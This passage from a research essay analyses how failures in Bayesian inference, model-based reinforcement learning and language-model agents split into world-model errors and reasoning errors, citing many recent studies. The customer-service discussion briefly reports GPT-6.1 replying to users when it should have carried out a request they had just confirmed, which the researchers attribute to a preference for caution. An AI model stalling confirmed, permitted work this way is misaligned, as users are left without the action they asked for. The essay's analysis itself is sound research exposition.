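The assumptions and the calculation are separate in the code, but a fault in one can show up in the other. The statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a rule of thumb in *The folk theorem of statistical computing* (2008): "When you have computational problems, often there's a problem with your model." His *A little story of the Folk Theorem of Statistical Computing* (2016) describes a simple regression that was still far from a stable answer after 2,000 steps because the model lacked a constant term. *All About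 That Bayes* (2026) reports that a participant in a focus group of software researchers likewise traced every such failure to a mistaken assumption about how the data arose.

Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) explain why this happens in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*. When a flexible model fits the data well, the plausible parameter values usually form one smooth region that an algorithm can easily explore. When no parameter values fit well, the posterior is a mixture of the best of the bad explanations, often with gaps between them. They compare this posterior to the seafloor, which would look rough if the ocean were drained.

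There are exceptions in both directions. The normal example is equally easy to compute however badly the measurement fits the assumptions. The centred eight-schools model is hard to compute, although its assumptions are no worse than those of the non-centred form. Some models are difficult because the data provide little information about their unknowns. *Declining exponentials* (Gelman, 2022) gives the example of a sum of decaying curves that Stan can fail to fit until the user adds prior information. Adding that information changes the model, but the original model was not necessarily false.

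The folk theorem is therefore a better guide to where to look first than to which part is at fault. In *When MCMC fails* (2021), Gelman objects to the common habit of running the algorithm for longer when problems appear, which may only delay the search for a bug or a weak prior. Simulated data can help with that search. If the algorithm works on realistic data simulated from the model but has trouble with the real data, the assumptions are the most likely cause. If it has trouble with both, the cause may be the way the model is written or the algorithm itself.

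When the model is wrong, better inference can make predictions worse, as it did for machine translation. Yao and colleagues simulated data from two equal clusters, centred on −10 and 10, and fitted a model that allowed only one. The exact posterior put nearly all its probability on one cluster, so its predictions missed half the data. Separate runs of the algorithm got stuck, some at one cluster and some at the other. Combining these runs, with weights chosen for predictive accuracy, gave much better predictions than the exact posterior. Fixing the model itself would mean allowing two clusters.

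### Networks that replace the calculation

MCMC starts from scratch on every dataset, which is slow. Amortised inference avoids this by training a neural network on many examples to produce an approximate posterior in a single pass. Some AI researchers hope to use large networks this way.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split such a network's error into two parts. A variational autoencoder consists of a generator, which turns hidden variables into images, and a recognition network, which infers the hidden variables from an image. The recognition network can output only posteriors of a certain shape, such as bell curves in which the variables are independent. The approximation gap is the loss that remains with the best posterior of that shape. The amortisation gap is the further loss because the network does not find that best one:

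log p(x) − L(q) = [log p(x) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q)]

Here p(x) is the probability of image x under the generator, q is the network's posterior, and q* is the best posterior of the permitted shape. The score L reaches log p(x) only if the posterior is exact. To find q*, the researchers optimised the posterior separately for each image. They checked their estimates of log p(x) with bidirectional Monte Carlo on simulated images.

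| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

On the photographs, most of the error came from the network's failure to find the best permitted answer, so allowing more flexible shapes would address the smaller part. On the clothing images, a larger recognition network reduced this kind of error, called the amortisation gap, from 4.22 to 3.09.

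The two components were not independent, because the generator and the recognition network had trained together. Cremer and colleagues found that the generator had adapted to the shape available for inference. For digits, the best simple bell curve left a gap of 1.43 when the generator had trained with simple bell curves, but about 25 when it had trained with a more flexible shape. An engineer who swapped in a simpler inference method after training would see a large inference error that the original system did not have.

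*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for amortised inference, explains that the output of a network trained on simulations can drift away from the model's own posterior when real data look unlike those simulations. MCMC does not depend on such training, so it still targets that posterior. In an amortised system, a wrong assumption can therefore make the model's posterior misleading and also cause the network to approximate that posterior badly. Ordinary simulation-based calibration can miss the second error, because its test data come from the same source as the training data.

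Säilynoja and colleagues found a case of this kind with two models of human decision-making that combine behaviour with brain measurements. The networks for both models passed the ordinary test. When the researchers based the test on two real datasets, the second model's network was badly miscalibrated on both for one quantity, the average time the brain takes to encode what a person sees. They suggest that the model might need refining. But the failure is direct evidence of a problem with the network's inference, and a better-trained network might pass with the same model. If MCMC can run on that model, using it in place of the network would help to tell the two explanations apart.

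Engineers can also screen the data before relying on the network. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) proposes a test that compares real data with the data expected from the training simulations. The engineer sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of ordinary simulated datasets would exceed it. In the paper's experiments, the test sometimes missed mild contamination.

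One repair, described in BayesFlow 2, is to add outliers to the simulations, which changes the assumed model and trades some accuracy for robustness. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, instead train networks partly on real data, penalising answers that conflict with Bayes' rule. This made comparisons between models more reliable even when the models were badly wrong, provided the likelihood could be computed. The method corrects the inference but leaves any false assumptions in the models.

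## Planning with a learned simulator: swapping in the true one

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns its assumptions about the world from experience, whereas people write those of a probabilistic program. The agent acts, records what happens, and trains a neural network to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and the action. The trained network simulates the agent's surroundings. Some agents use it to plan, testing many sequences of actions before each move and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. Others practise in it to learn a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Both methods reduce the need for trial and error in the real world, which is slow for a robot and dangerous for a car.

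The learned simulator is the agent's world model, and planning or practicing with it is the agent's inference. Many of these agents work in games or test environments that are themselves computer programs, so engineers can often run a substitution test on each part. The game or environment program is the true simulator, and the planner can use it in place of the learned one.

### The two-by-two test

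In this invented example, a warehouse robot delivers 60 parcels a day when it could deliver 100. Its learned simulator wrongly predicts that it can drive through a narrow gap between two shelves, where it gets stuck in reality. Its ordinary planner compares only a few routes. The engineers also have the true simulator and an exhaustive planner, which compares every route. They try all four combinations of simulator and planner and count the parcels the robot actually delivers with each.

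| | Ordinary planner | Exhaustive planner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 60 | 40 |
| True simulator | 70 | 100 |

The ordinary planner seldom finds the gap, so it loses only 10 parcels to the simulator's error. The exhaustive planner always finds the gap and keeps sending the robot into it. The true simulator has no false shortcut, and exhaustive search gains 30 parcels with it.

An engineer needs all four cells to see that each repair is worth much more when combined with the other. An engineer who tried only the exhaustive planner would see deliveries fall and might conclude that the planner had never been the problem. With only the true simulator, deliveries would rise by 10, and the engineer might blame the planner for the other 30 lost parcels.

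In practice, few problems are small enough for an exhaustive planner, so engineers have to use a longer search instead, which can miss part of the inference error. If the agent learned a policy by practising in its simulator, the swap means training it again in the true one. No true simulator exists for a robot in a real warehouse, so engineers can only swap in a more accurate one.

### Dividing the blame

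As in the route example, each part's share of the blame for the 40 lost parcels depends on which part the engineers replace first.

| Order of replacement | Parcels blamed on the simulator | Parcels blamed on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator first | 10 | 30 |
| Planner first | 60 | −20 |
| Average | 35 | 5 |

The identity used for the three routes requires replacing the planner first, because its model term is the loss a perfect reasoner would have with the agent's model. Here the model term is 60 and the inference term is −20.

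The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share out what a group achieves together. For each order in which the members could join the group, one records how much the total rises when a given member joins. The member's Shapley value is the average of those rises over all orders. For the robot:

simulator: ½ × [(70 − 60) + (100 − 40)] = 35

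planner: ½ × [(40 − 60) + (100 − 70)] = 5

Shapley values always add up to the total and do not favour either order, but they are a poor guide to what to repair first. The planner's value of 5 suggests that a better planner would help a little, but installing one without correcting the simulator would lose 20 parcels a day. An engineer with time for only one repair should look at the four original scores.

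### From one-step errors to lost reward

When no true simulator is available, theory can still put an upper bound on the harm the learned one does. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the main result, the simulation lemma, to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. No policy can then earn more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

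Now suppose the simulator's predicted rewards are wrong by at most ε<sub>r</sub>, and that its probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most ε. For any fixed policy:

|predicted value − true value| ≤ ε<sub>r</sub>/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>

The second term comes from compounding. Each step adds at most ε to the probability that the simulated run has diverged from the real one, so after t steps that probability is at most tε. After the runs diverge, each later reward can be off by at most 1. Summing γ<sup>t</sup> × tε over all steps gives γε/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>. Errors in the predicted rewards do not compound, so they matter less over long horizons.

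Let D stand for the whole right-hand side. The simulator may overrate the agent's chosen policy by as much as D and underrate the best policy by as much. If the chosen policy scores p less in the simulator than the best available policy, the agent's real loss is at most 2D + p. The 2D term limits the harm from the model, and p measures how far the agent's reasoning fell short by the simulator's estimates. Engineers can estimate p without a true simulator by running a longer search in the learned one.

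The model's part of the bound is often too loose to use. With γ at 0.99 and perfect reward predictions, a one-step error of 0.1% gives a D of 9.9, which allows a loss of up to 19.8 out of a possible 100. An error of 1% gives a D of 99 and allows a loss of up to 198, which is more than the agent could ever earn.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces this looseness to how earlier proofs handle compounding. If a run has a 99% chance of staying on course at each step, its chance of having departed after 200 steps is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%, but the sum above gives 200%. Using the correct probability at every step lowers D from 99 to about 50. The paper proves a bound that is tight even in its constants, so any general improvement would require further assumptions.

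Even a tight bound describes the worst case. It takes ε from the state where the simulator is least accurate, which the agent may never visit, and it assumes that a run that departs never recovers. The survey also gives a version that uses the average error on the training data instead, but adds a penalty for how much the agent's policy differs from the one that collected the data. This version therefore guarantees little about a planner that finds new strategies.

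*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler bound for an agent that simulates each option for a fixed number of steps and then evaluates the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The error in an option's value is at most the number of steps times the one-step error, plus the error in the evaluation. The agent is sure to choose correctly only if the best option leads by more than twice that amount. With 20 steps, a 1% error at each step and perfect evaluation, the lead would have to exceed 0.4. If a network predicts the final value directly, the lead only has to exceed twice the network's prediction error, however many steps the task takes. But such a network merges the simulation with the evaluation, so engineers have no separate simulator to swap out.

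### When more planning does harm

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) studies how far ahead an agent should plan. If the agent's model is exact, planning less far ahead than the task requires can only make the plan worse. If the agent has estimated its model from limited data, planning less far ahead can give a better plan. Looking further ahead increases the number of policies that could come out best, so the planner is more likely to pick one that fits the accidents of a small dataset. Similarly, a complicated curve that passes through every data point can predict worse than a simple one.

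A short horizon is thus a useful inference error, like the narrow beam in machine translation. The best horizon length depends on the model's accuracy, which can vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) therefore sets a separate horizon for each state according to how much error the simulator accumulates around it. In its experiments, agents with these varying horizons learned more efficiently than model-based and model-free alternatives.

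A planner can also do harm by favoring plans that the simulator overrates, which researchers call model exploitation. This happens because it chooses the plan with the highest predicted score, and overrating a plan raises that score. Suppose every plan is really worth 50, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking of 10 plans will have a predicted score of about 65 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 82, though both are still worth 50. If the most overrated plans are also bad ones, like the route through the gap in the shelves, a longer search raises the predicted score but lowers the real one.

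Current world models tend to overestimate how well the agents that use them will perform. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DIAMOND, which generates the next image of a video game, on the table-tennis game Pong, with a policy trained entirely inside DIAMOND. Over 48 games, DIAMOND's predicted score was too high by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 points after 2,000, and it was never too low. They also tested LeWM, which predicts a compressed representation of each image, on tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube. A planner using LeWM failed 23 of 30 tasks, and LeWM had predicted success in 21 of those 23.

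These results are consistent with exploitation but do not show how much of the optimism came from it. Li and colleagues did not compare planners that searched for different lengths of time. Also, unlike the game DIAMOND had learned, the Pong test game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. That could lower the real score without any exploitation.

### Finding the steps that mattered

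Knowing that a simulator is at fault does not show which of its many errors did the damage. Li and colleagues developed a method, counterfactual debugging, that starts from one recorded run in the real environment and keeps the agent's policy fixed:

1. Choose a set of steps at which the world model will supply what happens next.
2. Replay the run, using the recorded events at all other steps.
3. If a swap takes the run off its recorded course, let the world model generate everything from then on, since the recording no longer applies.
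4. Compare the final score with the recorded one.

This gives the real score when no steps are swapped and the world model's score when all of them are. Each step's Shapley value is its share of the difference between the two scores, averaged over all the orders in which the steps could be swapped.

A run of 1,860 steps has 2<sup>1,860</sup> possible sets of swaps, far too many to try. The method therefore splits the run in half, treats each half as a single part, calculates the two Shapley values, and discards any half whose value is close to zero. It then repeats the process on whatever remains, reaching single steps after 11 rounds.

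This works reliably only if few steps matter and their effects roughly add up when grouped. The important steps must also all change the score in the same direction. Otherwise a harmful error and a helpful one in the same half could cancel out, and the method would discard both. Engineers must also be able to restart the world model from any recorded state.

In the main demonstration, the ordinary game of Pong served as the world model. The "real world" was the same game with the agent's view blacked out at 15 random steps. According to the paper's main text, the agent's score fell from 21 to 15, although an appendix lists a drop of only three points for this run. Counterfactual debugging identified two blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, as the causes. The first led to a lost point, but not until step 600. After most of the other blackouts, the paddle recovered within a few moves. When the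 researchers removed only the two identified blackouts and replayed the game, the agent regained its full score.

The method needed 156 replays to find them, while a version without the halving failed even with 5,000. The reported 100% success rate on Pong is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose how many blackouts to remove by checking how many of the method's own top choices it took to restore the score. Stronger evidence comes from a small grid world, where they planted one, two or five penalties at known steps and the method identified exactly those steps in runs of up to a million steps.

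The order of repair matters here too. In a 500-step run of Pong, the agent lost four points because of two blackouts, at steps 140 and 463. Removing only the earlier one restored all four points, while removing only the later one restored two. Engineers who remove the earlier blackout first would therefore attribute all four points to it, while those who start with the later one would attribute two points to each. Averaging over the two orders attributes three points to the earlier blackout and one to the later.

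### Small errors with large effects

DIAMOND and LeWM had no planted errors, so Li and colleagues tested the method by repairing the world model's predictions. They inserted real events into its predicted run, starting with the steps that had the most blame, until the predicted outcome matched the real one. They compared this with starting from the steps where the model's next prediction was least accurate. The table shows the average number of insertions needed with each ranking.

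| How the researchers ranked the steps | DIAMOND, runs of 100 steps | LeWM, runs of 10 blocks of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Blame, size only | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Blame, steps that widened the gap first | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Error in the predicted image | 6.0 | not applicable |
| Error in the internal representation | 7.3 | 6.4 |

Ranking by the size of the blame did slightly better than ranking by prediction error for both models. The best result for DIAMOND came from a ranking that did worse than prediction error for LeWM. The method's conditions also held less well than in the planted tests. In the LeWM runs, the interactions between blocks were about as large as the blocks' own shares of the blame, so repairing one block changed how much the others mattered. Fewer than half of the 45 runs could be repaired by fixing fewer than five of the ten blocks.

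Individual cases show more clearly why prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to performance. In one case the researchers chose by hand, a driving model called Alpamayo waited at a red light at night. The world model OmniDreams generated the car's camera view, in which the light turned green within two seconds. The car drove 5.85 metres, compared with 0.10 metres when it used images from a reconstruction of the real drive.

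The researchers divided the drive into nine segments and tried all 512 combinations of reconstructed and generated images. Using reconstructed images for a single early segment, from 1.05 to 1.85 seconds, was enough to keep the car still. That segment had the third-lowest prediction error of the nine. OmniDreams correctly kept the light red when it started from reconstructed images, as it does for each prediction in the error measure. The light changed only when OmniDreams worked from its own generated images, so small errors could build up.

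In another hand-picked case, a world model predicted that a humanoid robot would stand up, but it fell over backwards. The four segments with the largest prediction errors were wrong by up to 250 millimetres, but replacing those predictions with what really happened closed only 3% of the gap in score. Two segments that the method did identify as responsible had errors of 16 and 14 millimetres.

Counterfactual debugging explains why an agent scored less than its world model predicted, not why it scored less than it could have, so it does not test the planner. With the true simulator and its ordinary planner, the warehouse robot delivers 70 parcels, exactly as predicted. This leaves no gap for the method to explain, although a better planner would deliver 30 more.

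### Agent errors and impossible tasks

Sometimes an agent fails because the task has no solution. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a testing tool that looks for these cases with an independent search. AIProbe generates thousands of tasks by varying features such as grid size and obstacle positions. For each task, the search tries sequences of actions in the true simulator until it finds one that reaches the goal safely. AIProbe records an agent error if the search succeeds and the agent fails, and an environment error if the search establishes that no safe plan exists.

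In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. It failed about 6,815 of 10,000 tasks, and the search found that every task it failed was impossible. Mehta and colleagues then tested three deliberately defective versions of the agent. One had no information about where the lava was, another had no penalty for entering it, and the third had both defects. Each failed an average of about 2,138 solvable tasks, so AIProbe's counts did not distinguish the missing information, which is a world-model error, from the missing penalty, which is an objective error. The researchers intended AIProbe only as a first stage, before any attempt to locate the fault within the agent.

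A defect can also reduce the number of failures. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, AIProbe found about 263 agent errors with the original agent but 96 to 125 with the defective versions. The defects made the agent's aircraft fly faster and farther, which happened to keep it clear of the other aircraft.

AIProbe's verdicts depend on the quality of its search. In the game Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, so it could not assign fault for them. In a navigation test with several agents, it classified 34 tasks as impossible, while breadth-first search, which tries all short plans before longer ones, classified none as impossible and ran out of time on 128. The search also needs each action to have the same result every time, so AIProbe could not classify the failures of a simulated walking robot whose physics varied slightly between runs.

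*ProbeAgent* (2026) avoids the search by giving every test a reference solution, so a solution is known to exist before the agent starts. After diagnosing an error, it builds a related environment, validates the new test, and checks whether the same agent makes the error again. A recurring error is less likely to be an accident, but it could still come from the agent's world model or its inference.

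In the two-by-two table, AIProbe compares the agent as it is with a thorough search in the true simulator. This can show that 40 parcels are missing, but not how to divide them between the agent's simulator and its planner. Dividing them requires filling the other two cells, which takes access to both components.

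## Language-model agents that read the situation correctly and act wrongly

In a language model, one network both holds what the model has learned about the world and chooses the answer or action, so engineers can't replace a simulator or planner separately as they can in the warehouse robot. Researchers can still ask the model for the facts that matter to a decision. If it gives them correctly but acts wrongly, that is some evidence that its inference is at fault.

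### Missing facts and failed recall

The simplest case is a wrong answer to a factual question. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, point out that the model may lack the fact, or may have it and still answer wrongly. The first is a gap in the world model, and the second is an inference error.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers asked it the same question six times, once taking the most probable words and five times choosing words partly at random. They counted the fact as stored if all six answers were correct and as missing if none were, and excluded questions with mixed results. They then repeated the questions the model had answered correctly, with different text before them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an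 instruction to be entirely factual and precise.

Across three small models, that harmless kind of instruction led to wrong answers on about 4% to 12% of the facts they held. Adding three question-and-answer pairs with wrong answers before the question raised the range to 11% to 24%. These figures are harder to interpret, because a model that continues a pattern of wrong answers may be pursuing the wrong aim.

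Simhi and colleagues tried the same repair on both faults by adding an instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text". The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the wrong answers when the model held the fact, but at most 3.2% when it did not. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source, or should decline to answer.

A model gets many facts right only some of the time. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a fact as accessible if at least one rewording of the question, change of instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. They then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting false answers. The seven that rely on signs of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the errors they flagged when the fact was accessible, and about 4% when it was not. Methods that bring in outside knowledge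 corrected about 20% of the errors about inaccessible facts.

The label "inaccessible" is provisional, since one more rewording might produce the right answer. The test can also overestimate what a model knows, because it counts a single lucky guess as knowledge. When one of the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers that were both confident and inaccessible fell from 36% to 4%.

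In larger models, failed recall is the more common fault. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after seeing the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of which reversed the fact. A model might name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

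GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. In models trained to reason, reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall immediately, but no more than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

The test makes storage easier to show than recall, since success on either of two tasks counts as storage but recall requires all four answers. Even so, when the models could pick from a list, they did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, which suggests that they had stored the facts. More training data or a larger model may fill in missing facts. When recall fails, Calderon and colleagues recommend training the model further to use what it has stored, or giving it time to reason.

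### Supplying the plan and the facts

An agent can fail to carry out a long series of steps even when it has nothing to recall or plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If "river" is 14, "chair" is −30 and "bread" is 9, the correct replies are 14, −16 and −7. Because the models are given both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), they can fail only in execution.

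All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth turn Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Mistakes compound as a simulator's one-step errors do. At a constant accuracy p per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or 69 steps at 99%. Reaching one half by step 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5%, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

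Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by editing the record of the model's earlier replies. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more often the model made a new mistake at turn 100. They scored each update against the previous total, right or wrong, so an old mistake did not count twice. Very large models were almost perfect when the record had no errors but still got worse when it did.

Reasoning before each reply removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier total was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of long tasks with simple or given plans, found that isolating each reasoning step improved reliability more than just shortening the text the model had to work from.

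Execution is harder to isolate in realistic tasks. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a model given human-written plans completed only 38.5% of the plans and 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions left the web page unchanged. Some of these failures may be execution errors, but others may come from false beliefs about what a button or link does.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports a substitution test of the execution stage. After an agent declared what type of plan it would use, a procedure designed for that type carried out the plan in place of a general-purpose one. This raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, success rose only from 36% to 44%, so most failures there had some other cause or needed a better repair.

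### Asking about the facts and the action separately

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* tests single decisions in the middle of a task. It compares seventeen fast systems, which choose from a list of actions in one pass without writing any reasoning, with GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. The researchers stopped each task partway, gave the model the goal, the record so far and every permitted action, and asked for the next action. They also asked factual questions about the same state, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was holding.

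The model answered each question separately, so no answer could influence another. The researchers worked out the correct actions using only information the agent had already received. They collected 19,663 such states from simulated households, grid worlds, cooking games, customer service, coding and other tasks. The table shows the four possible outcomes for two of the fast systems, JEV and Gemma-4-31B, and for GPT-6.1.

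| Outcome | JEV | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact right, action right | 66.0% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Every fact right, action wrong | 17.3% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| A fact wrong, action right | 10.4% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| A fact wrong, action wrong | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

GPT-6.1 acted wrongly in 11.6% of states. In 9.9% of states it acted wrongly despite getting every fact right, so 85% of its errors followed a correct reading of the situation. Across the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, this share ranged from 73% to 85%. These systems also chose a correct action in 62% to 70% of the states where they got a fact wrong.

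The 85% share of errors that followed correct reading is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly in 94.3% of states, so if misreading had no effect on its actions, about 94.3% of its errors would follow correct reading. The actual share is lower because GPT-6.1 acted wrongly more often in the states it misread (30%) than in the others (10.5%). But it misread so few states that better reading could not help much. Cutting the error rate in those states to 10.5% would lower its overall error rate only from 11.6% to 10.5%.

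Some of the remaining actions scored as errors are not errors. In the three simulated environments, the researchers searched ahead from each action they had scored as wrong. In the cases where GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly, the action it chose was as good as any other 34% of the time in the household, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often replied to the user when the correct action in the answer key was to carry out a request the user had just confirmed. The researchers attribute this to a preference for caution, which would make it a difference in aims.

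The errors also cluster on particular states. Fourteen of the fast systems all got every fact right and the action wrong on the same 141 states. By chance, we would expect no such states. GPT-6.1 acted correctly on only 40% of them. Something about the states themselves must cause these errors, such as a difficult decision, a relevant fact that nobody asked about, or an answer key that is too strict.

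An experiment on customer records gives stronger evidence of faulty reasoning. The researchers edited one field so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Gemma and two other models answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

Direct questions can also understate what a model has taken in. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared models' statements about hidden information in games with estimates from activation probes, which extract the same information from the network's internal activity. The probes were more accurate for four of the five quantities tested, so a model that answers wrongly may still have the right information internally. This could help explain why a model sometimes misreads a fact but acts correctly, although in many of those cases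 the fact may not have mattered. Sobotka and colleagues also found that acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games.

### When the questions are enough

When an agent answers questions about its situation correctly but then acts wrongly, this is evidence of faulty reasoning only if the questions covered what the decision required. Suppose a household robot has to put a clean mug on a shelf, and researchers ask it three questions.

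| True state | Where is the robot? | What is it holding? | Did its last action succeed? | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug is clean | Kitchen | Mug | Yes | Go to the shelf |
| Mug is dirty | Kitchen | Mug | Yes | Wash the mug |

The robot answers all three questions correctly but goes to the shelf even though the mug is dirty. It may know that the mug is dirty and have forgotten to wash it, which is an inference error, or it may just as well believe that the mug is clean, which is a false state belief. The three answers are the same whether the mug is clean or dirty, so even a perfect reasoner could not choose the right action from them alone.

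*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* turns this into a condition that researchers can check without running any model. Let S be a group of states that share the same true answers, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in state s. The questions are sufficient for that group if at least one action is correct in every state:

⋂<sub>s∈S</sub> G(s) ≠ ∅

The condition fails for the mug because the two sets share no action. Asking whether the mug is clean would put the two states into separate groups, each with its own correct action.

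Comparing states two at a time is not enough to show that the questions are sufficient. Suppose three states share the same answers to the questions, and the correct actions are A or B in the first, B or C in the second, and A or C in the third. Any two states have a correct action in common, but no action is correct in all three. A program can check every group of states in a small simulated world, but in data from real tasks, a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the questions are sufficient.

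Even when researchers ask enough questions, they may test only what the model believes about the current state. A robot might know that a mug is dirty but put it in the microwave because it wrongly expects the microwave to clean it. To attribute a failure to faulty inference, researchers also have to know that the model has the relevant rules.

### Composing the answers in code

The researchers therefore built 1,200 states that met the condition and included the rules. In some, a support agent had to follow a refund policy, and in others, a home robot had to follow a house protocol. Each state listed four rules in order, and the model had to apply the first one whose condition held, or a default action if none did. The record established eight yes-or-no facts. The rules depended on four of them, and the other four suggested plausible but wrong actions.

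They compared the model's ordinary choice with two repairs. The first put the model's own answers to the factual questions into the record before asking it for an action. In the second, a short program chose the action by applying the rules to the model's answers.

| System | Ordinary choice | With its own answers added | Program applied to its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
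| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Clef-27B | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

The last column is a substitution test that replaces the model's reasoning with exact reasoning. If each wrong action loses one point, the cost identity for the three routes applies here too. JEV loses 20.9 points per hundred states. With perfect reasoning from its own answers, it would lose 0.4, which is the model term, so the other 20.5 come from inference.

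This division assumes that JEV acts on the same beliefs it reports. But a direct question may make a model pick out a fact that it would overlook when choosing an action. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the record raised JEV's accuracy by about eight points, which is some evidence of this. When JEV received only the facts and the rules, without the record, it chose correctly every time. So it could find the facts and apply the rules, but often failed when it had to do both at once.

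JEV skipped a rule that applied and used a later one in half of its 251 errors. Clef's errors more often came from facts outside the rules, and removing those facts raised its accuracy from about 59% to 92%.

GPT-6.1 showed the reverse of its pattern on the large benchmark. It chose correctly in 92.8% of the constructed states, and always did so when given only the facts. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Adding its own answers to the record barely helped, because they repeated its misreadings. For this model and these tasks, the main fault was a false belief about the state.

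Code can take over the decision only if someone can write the rules down, as Cruise's designers did for collisions.

### The missing sub-goal

Supplying facts helped much less on states from the original benchmark. When the researchers gave the systems the correct answers to all the factual questions in 2,783 states, accuracy rose by only 3 to 7 points for most of the fast systems and by 1.3 points for GPT-6.1. Part of the benefit came from seeing the questions, even without answers. Supplying a model's own answers could also do harm. For JEV, those answers corrected 32% of the wrong actions that had followed a correct reading, but they also spoiled a few per cent of the correct actions, which were much more numerous.

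The benchmark's questions were not designed to cover everything a decision needs, so the researchers wrote a fuller set for 644 ALFWorld states. This set included where the agent had last seen each object it needed and which places it had not yet searched. They also tried naming the next sub-goal, such as "search" or "go to the destination". The table shows the accuracy of four systems with correct information added.

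| System | Nothing added | Relevant facts | Next sub-goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 71.6% | 76.9% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Torchcast-27B | 48.6% | 64.1% | 76.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5% | 76.9% | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | 95.3% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

For the three fast systems, naming the sub-goal helped more than listing the facts. Listing the facts even lowered Gemma's accuracy, from 65.9% to 34.1%, in states where it had seen one of the objects it needed but not another. In those states, a list of unsearched places often led it to search when it should have fetched the object it had seen.

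A missing sub-goal can come from faulty reasoning or a wrong world model, because an agent has to infer sub-goals from the goal, the current state and how the world works. If the robot knows that the mug is dirty, that the task requires a clean one and that the sink will clean it, then failing to choose "wash the mug" is a reasoning error. If it does not know that the sink will clean the mug, its world model has a gap.

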